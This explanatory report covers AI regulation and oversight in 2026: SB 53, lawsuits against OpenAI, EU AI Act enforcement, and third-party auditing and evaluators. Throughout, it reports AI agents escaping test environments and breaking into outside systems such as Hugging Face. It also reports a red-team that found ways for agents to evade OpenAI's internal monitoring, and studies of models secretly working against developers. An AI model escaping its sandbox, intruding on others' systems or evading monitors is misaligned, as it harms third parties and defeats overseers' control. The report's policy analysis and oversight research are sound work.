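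According to Pho, state senator Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed SB 1047 and later signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to have safeguards as well as disclose its approach. It might not have prevented the intrusion, though, because OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated.

### California goes to court without relying on SB 53

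A watchdog group first accused a company of breaking SB 53 in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers. OpenAI read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and said it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own duties, because a company can interpret its own ambiguous wording in its favor.

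In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Forlini (2026) that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this claim should be much easier to prove than one about what a framework means.

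California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company.

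California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

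The complaint is based on two older state laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and doesn't list SB 53 as a basis. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 could enter the case indirectly. But as of early December 2026, no attorney general was known to have sought a penalty under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws hadn't yet taken effect.

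Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they offer remedies other than fines. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine. The unfair competition law allows fines of only $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order a company to change how it operates. Under nuisance law, a court can order a company to remove a danger to the public. Several Californian cities and counties used nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards cleaning up old homes. Proving that an AI test endangers the public in a similar way would be new and difficult.

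The suit also gives some idea of how much a state can find out about a company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even an attorney general with subpoena power spent months without a full list of incidents. A company has a reason to withhold such a list if it expects the list to appear in a lawsuit.

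### What a $1 million penalty can deter

A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and only 0.2% even for the smallest company that SB 53 can penalise.

The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The developer in the earlier example gained $200 million by skipping a safety test. Even if punishment were certain, California would have to prove more than 200 violations, all penalized at the maximum, to cancel that gain. If the probability of punishment, *p*, is 0.25, as in that example, it would have to prove more than 800. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so each state would need 68 violations if punishment were certain and 268 if *p* is 0.25. SB 53 doesn't specify whether skipping a test once is one violation or a new one for every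 day the model remains on sale. New York's law sets a daily penalty of $1,000 for a company that fails to register, but no daily penalty for one that breaks its framework.

The same penalty may work better for paperwork. Suppose an honest summary of a risk assessment costs $200,000 to prepare, watchdogs notice nine out of ten missing summaries, and the attorney general penalises half of those companies. Then *p* is 0.45 and the expected penalty is $450,000, so publishing is cheaper. This changes if the summary would reveal a problem that could delay a release or frighten investors, because the company then has far more than $200,000 to gain by leaving it out.

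A company found to have broken a safety law could lose more than the fine. Customers might leave, and people suing it for negligence could try to use the finding as evidence. These effects are hard to estimate, and they depend on an attorney general bringing a case.

### Is mandatory disclosure the right place to start?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the states' approach in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 53's first year supports part of this argument, because the law's detailed list of reportable incidents did not cover the first big incident. A general duty to report any escape from a test environment might have lasted better, though officials would have had to sort through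 many harmless cases.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a longer assessment in November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. On this view, SB 53 is valuable mainly because it produces evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

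Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. After finishing their work on the report, some contributors joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers at OpenAI. Many experts in this small field have similar ties.

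Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law, because the statute has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The group predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has been roughly right so far, since both public accusations under SB 53 came from watchdogs and reached the public through Fortune.

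The text of SB 53 supports the critics on this point. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the law gives it no right to enter a laboratory, inspect a model or test a company's figures. The attorney general can investigate, as Bonta has done, but usually needs a reason to start. Illinois will be the first of the three states to require regular audits, and the first of these are more than a year away.

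Americans for Responsible Innovation raises another objection that better checking wouldn't resolve. If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 doesn't itself oblige the company to reduce that risk. The company's framework may include such a duty, but the company can choose to leave it out. SB 53 also doesn't give any official the emergency power to withdraw a model. A developer could therefore comply with the law by publishing an accurate account of a serious danger and releasing the model the same day.

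Bailey and the Carnegie researchers could reply that the public would at least know about the danger, so customers, courts and legislators could respond. That reply is reasonable when harm builds up slowly, but weak when a model can break into other companies' systems within days.

### The next round of bills in California

California legislators introduced three more AI bills in December 2026: AB 1, SB 27 and SB 11. SB 11 proposes a moratorium, which would go well beyond SB 53, since SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a developer. All three bills were at the first stage that month. Under the state constitution, a committee normally can't act on a new bill for 30 days, and each bill must then pass both houses. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any that pass.

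## How does the European Union give a code of practice legal force?

SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever framework it writes for itself. The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to reduce risk into the statute, so a company can't weaken that duty by rewriting its own framework. But the Act says little about how to fulfill it. Those details are in a voluntary code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies with the law.

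### The duties in the Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Under Article 53, these providers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

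Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm in Europe. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it also covers a start-up that releases a very large model before earning much.

Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and keep the model secure. A Commission press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the systemic risks.

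The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. The Commission didn't appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel couldn't raise any alerts for the first ten months.

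### From a duty to a filing

"Assess and mitigate" is about as precise as a sign that asks motorists to drive considerately. The code's safety and security chapter breaks it into steps, which Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarise measure by measure. For a model that might be able to hack, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company describes how the harm could happen, for instance a model escaping its test network and attacking a hospital (Measure 2.2).
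2. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measures 3.2 and 3.4).
3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework (Measure 4.1).
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again (Measure 4.2).
5. It sends the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4).

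The company also files a report on each new model with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.

The company still chooses the tiers in step 3, and it could choose lenient ones. But the AI Office can read the whole framework and object that the tiers don't satisfy Article 55, whereas no Californian official can reject a framework for being too weak. Step 4 also resembles the promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic has signed the code, so it is still committed to a version of that promise in Europe.

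The code is more exact about incidents. A company has five days to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's staff connected their alarm to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, so a report would have been due by 25 July. California officials concluded that the same intrusion didn't have to be reported.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post, or if officials did not disclose it.

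### What a signature is worth

Signing the code gives a company a predictable way to show that it complies. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, so they know in advance what the AI Office will ask for. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". It might go through the code measure by measure and explain what it does instead. The Commission then decides whether that is good enough. The company has more freedom than a signatory, but it has more to prove and is less certain of the outcome.

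Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, so to fine a signatory for skipping a test, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act. The skipped test would be strong evidence because the company had publicly accepted the code as its way of complying. Companies have escaped commitments by loosening their own frameworks, but a signatory that left the code would still have to meet the same duty another way.

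### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the code, producing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies commented on the drafts. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

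The companies had unusual bargaining power over the text because the code would be of little use if the largest developers refused to sign. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the chairs had held workshops for model providers that other participants couldn't attend. By then, the third draft had moved some risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested. Lobbying may not explain the whole change, since discrimination is harder to measure in a general-purpose model than hacking skill.

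By August 2025 the main developers had divided as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and about 20 others, many of them small |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected to the transparency and copyright chapters, so it has to show in another way that it meets those duties. Mistral's chief executive joined more than 40 other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but signed the code a few weeks later.

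### Harmonised standards and the postponed rules

The Act treats the code as a stopgap until harmonised standards are ready. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the official European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Committees of experts, many of them from the industry, draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

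A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Toymakers, for example, can follow the EN 71 standards for hazards such as small parts and flammable materials instead of working out what the law means by a safe toy. The AI code doesn't give signatories this presumption.

Standards take years to write, which is a serious drawback in AI. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and policing. National governments were late too. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for the rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,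 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The delay was reasonable because companies would otherwise have had to follow rules that nobody had explained in detail. But it also shows that companies can escape a binding law for as long as lawmakers postpone it.

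### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. It exercises them through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts |
| 93 | Request that a company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
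| 101 | Fine a company for breaching the Act or for defying any of these demands |

A company can be fined for refusing a "request" under Article 93. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the same of requests for information. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, whereas an American attorney general who gets blog posts in reply to a subpoena has to go to court.

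The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission may ask for as much access as a company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators similar access in September 2026, but they can withdraw that promise.

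The European Commission's *Article 93* may slow enforcement, because the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, but companies would probably challenge such a drastic step if the Commission hadn't evaluated the model first. In an emergency, when a model threatens serious damage and there is initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening a formal case. None of the three American state laws gives an official that power.

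### What a fine could cost

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the ceiling as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is turnover, the maximum fine is

*F* = max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with €10 million in annual sales could therefore be fined more than that, while SB 53's main penalty wouldn't apply to it.

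OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be roughly $390 million, 390 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, a developer gained $200 million by skipping a safety test. A $390 million fine would deter that developer only if the Commission imposed it for more than half of such breaches (200 ÷ 390 ≈ 0.51). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

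To fine a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years from the end of the breach. For a breach that ended in September 2026, a request in September 2030 would extend the deadline to September 2035, and no further step could extend it beyond September 2036, not counting time spent in court.

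In October the Commission proposed similar time limits for AI systems inside very large online platforms and for systems that a company builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Digital Omnibus had just put both under the AI Office's direct supervision, adding to the office's work in the same summer that it gained its powers.

### A small staff and its first cases

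The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier reported a similar number for all the office's AI safety staff. These few dozen people oversee every frontier developer that sells in Europe, and each company knows far more about its own models than they do. The scientific panel can help, but most of its members have other jobs. Such a small staff may keep *p*, the probability of a penalty, low.

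The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't say which companies had received the requests, but she later described the topics as security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

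The Commission's language became sharper in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).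 By 6 December, the Commission hadn't fined a model provider or restricted a model under these powers.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The main reason to doubt this is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The intrusions happened during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests.

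The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk, so they already have this duty. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

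Another argument is that the exemption doesn't apply because Article 2 excludes "testing in real world conditions" from it, and the models ended up on real servers. The companies can reply that they were running closed tests that went wrong, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

A court would have to reconcile the exemption with Article 55. It could decide that "development" covers only models that a company later releases. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for what happened in July, because its power to fine began on 2 August and European law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would then need to find a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that still ignored escapes. It has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Evidence that they did would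 help it show a risk at European level.

The answer matters for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no obligations to the EU for that model.

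### Will other countries follow Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU without a treaty. A company that wants European customers must meet European rules, and if running two versions of a product is expensive, it may apply the strictest rules everywhere. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, many American companies extended some European privacy rights to customers elsewhere.

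This theory fits AI models in some respects. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for Europe. Companies also can't easily limit some safety measures to Europeans. If the code leads a company to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data, protect its weights better or isolate its test environments, people in every country benefit.

Other safeguards are easier to confine to Europe. A developer can filter answers more strictly for European users or release a model there later. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, and Apple delayed its AI features there. These cases show that large companies are willing to make Europeans wait, but not that the AI Act delays products, because both companies blamed other European laws, on privacy and competition. The company loses sales during a delay, but the delay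 also puts pressure on European politicians, whose voters and businesses have to manage with older tools.

Companies can also challenge penalties in court. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power. Intel appealed, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling in Intel's favour. A developer that expects to contest a fine for fifteen years may give it little weight today. An order to withdraw a model would be harder to put off, because appealing to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend it.

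American companies can also ask their own government for help. The US mission to the EU objected to the code while the experts were still drafting it, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology companies. The threat is credible because Europe sells far more goods to the United States than it buys. But Washington may be less willing than before to defend a company under investigation for the summer's intrusions, since the White House's task force has also warned developers about how they handle incidents.

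## Who checks that companies comply, and can the checkers be trusted?

Regulators in Brussels and California depend heavily on what companies tell them. External audits could reduce that dependence by having an outside body check whether a company does what a standard, a law or its own policy requires. Illinois's law and the White House accord both call for outside checks. But an auditor that wants the company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient.

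### What an auditor would examine

An audit of a frontier developer could cover whether its safety policy is adequate, whether staff follow it, and whether its models are safe. A company can fully comply with a weak policy, or comply with a strong one and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed a danger.

Suppose a company's policy requires it to test every new model for help with biological weapons. An auditor would need different access and skills for each question:

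| Question | What the auditor examines | Access | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy adequate? | Whether the test and its pass mark would catch a dangerous model | Unpublished risk assessments and the reasoning behind the policy | Biology and risk analysis |
| Do staff follow it? | Whether they ran the test before release, and who approved the result | Internal records, computer logs and interviews | Auditing and computer security |
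| Is the model safe? | Whether it can help build a weapon, and whether its filters can be beaten | The model, including a version without safeguards | Biology and AI testing |

Most outside checks so far have been model evaluations, which measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI had given METR the model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. Within weeks the same model took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Testing a model's abilities doesn't show whether the company's test network is secure, or why models were reaching the internet, as its staff had seen in May.

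A company can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI that requires it to assign responsibilities, assess risks, review its own work and correct mistakes. An accredited firm inspects these procedures and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly follow-up visits. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and about 15 months later its models began entering other organisations' systems because of a set-up mistake. The certificate may still have been accurate, since a company with good procedures can make such a mistake.

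In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it keeps for internal use. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain work if such audits were widely adopted.

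### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The regulator could ban a dishonest auditor and cut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the required measurements.

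Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of them had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
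3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise checks on factories under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

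About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and auditors known for leniency would still get more work if assignment weren't random.

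In an AI version, developers could pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire auditors and assign them to companies. But Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to choose from each year, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model. The engineers in Gujarat could also repeat a reading at the same pipe with the same equipment, while experts still disagree about how to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Repeat checks would work best on questions of fact, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it gave or whether its logs record an escape it didn't report.

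### Who audits the auditors?

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen could therefore have lost more than the audit fee by producing a hostile audit. At the time, the accounting profession mostly policed itself, with the large firms reviewing one another.

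Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the SEC supervises. The board decides which firms may audit companies listed in the United States, inspects their work, and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board. The same law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors, not managers, the job of choosing the auditor.

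But the company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

The board's record is mixed. In 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 after it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and reworked some of its files. Gujarat's auditors couldn't prepare this way because they didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat.

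Inspection does seem to help. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors open to inspection with those that weren't. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and doubts about whether clients would survive.

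Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. No such body currently supervises the organisations that assess frontier developers. An evaluator that missed an obvious danger might lose its reputation, but no authority could stop a company from hiring it again.

### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

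A regulator can also let a company's own staff do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw the 1,500 or so Boeing employees in this system.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software switched on by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that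 killed 346 people.

Boeing paid and promoted the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts after Boeing objected. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned companies from interfering with their work.

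AI regulators also have few staff and know less about the models than the developers do, so they will be tempted to delegate too. The safety staff that companies must appoint under the White House accord are in a weaker position than Boeing's employees were, because they have no legal duty to a regulator.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators who work in a company's offices might gain an insider's knowledge while remaining independent. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access and the right to publish without its editorial control. By mid-October, six METR employees had started work at Anthropic, using its equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

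OpenAI's four outside assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Each organisation gets the access that OpenAI thinks its project needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the projects but argues that the assessors get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

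Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish during 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. Under the newer agreements, the companies can still remove confidential information, but evaluators can tell readers how the cuts affect their conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

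These cuts can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help rival developers move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

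The evaluators have been willing to disagree with the companies. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

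Outside checks have also led to fixes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

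Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's published disagreements are evidence that it won't approve just anything. METR also says it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. But Gyges is right that the company controls the access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

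Other evaluators have closer business ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess, and names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture is large enough to survive losing that business, but Congress restricted this mix of auditing and other work for accountants after Enron. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the project to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

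### What the White House accord leaves open

The White House accord would not prevent such arrangements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could say it had kept its promise whether it hired experts for a year and gave them its internal records or paid a friendly consultant to spend a week on a narrow question.

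The accord also has no detailed standard for judging the controls, so two honest auditors could inspect the same laboratory and disagree about whether its controls were working.

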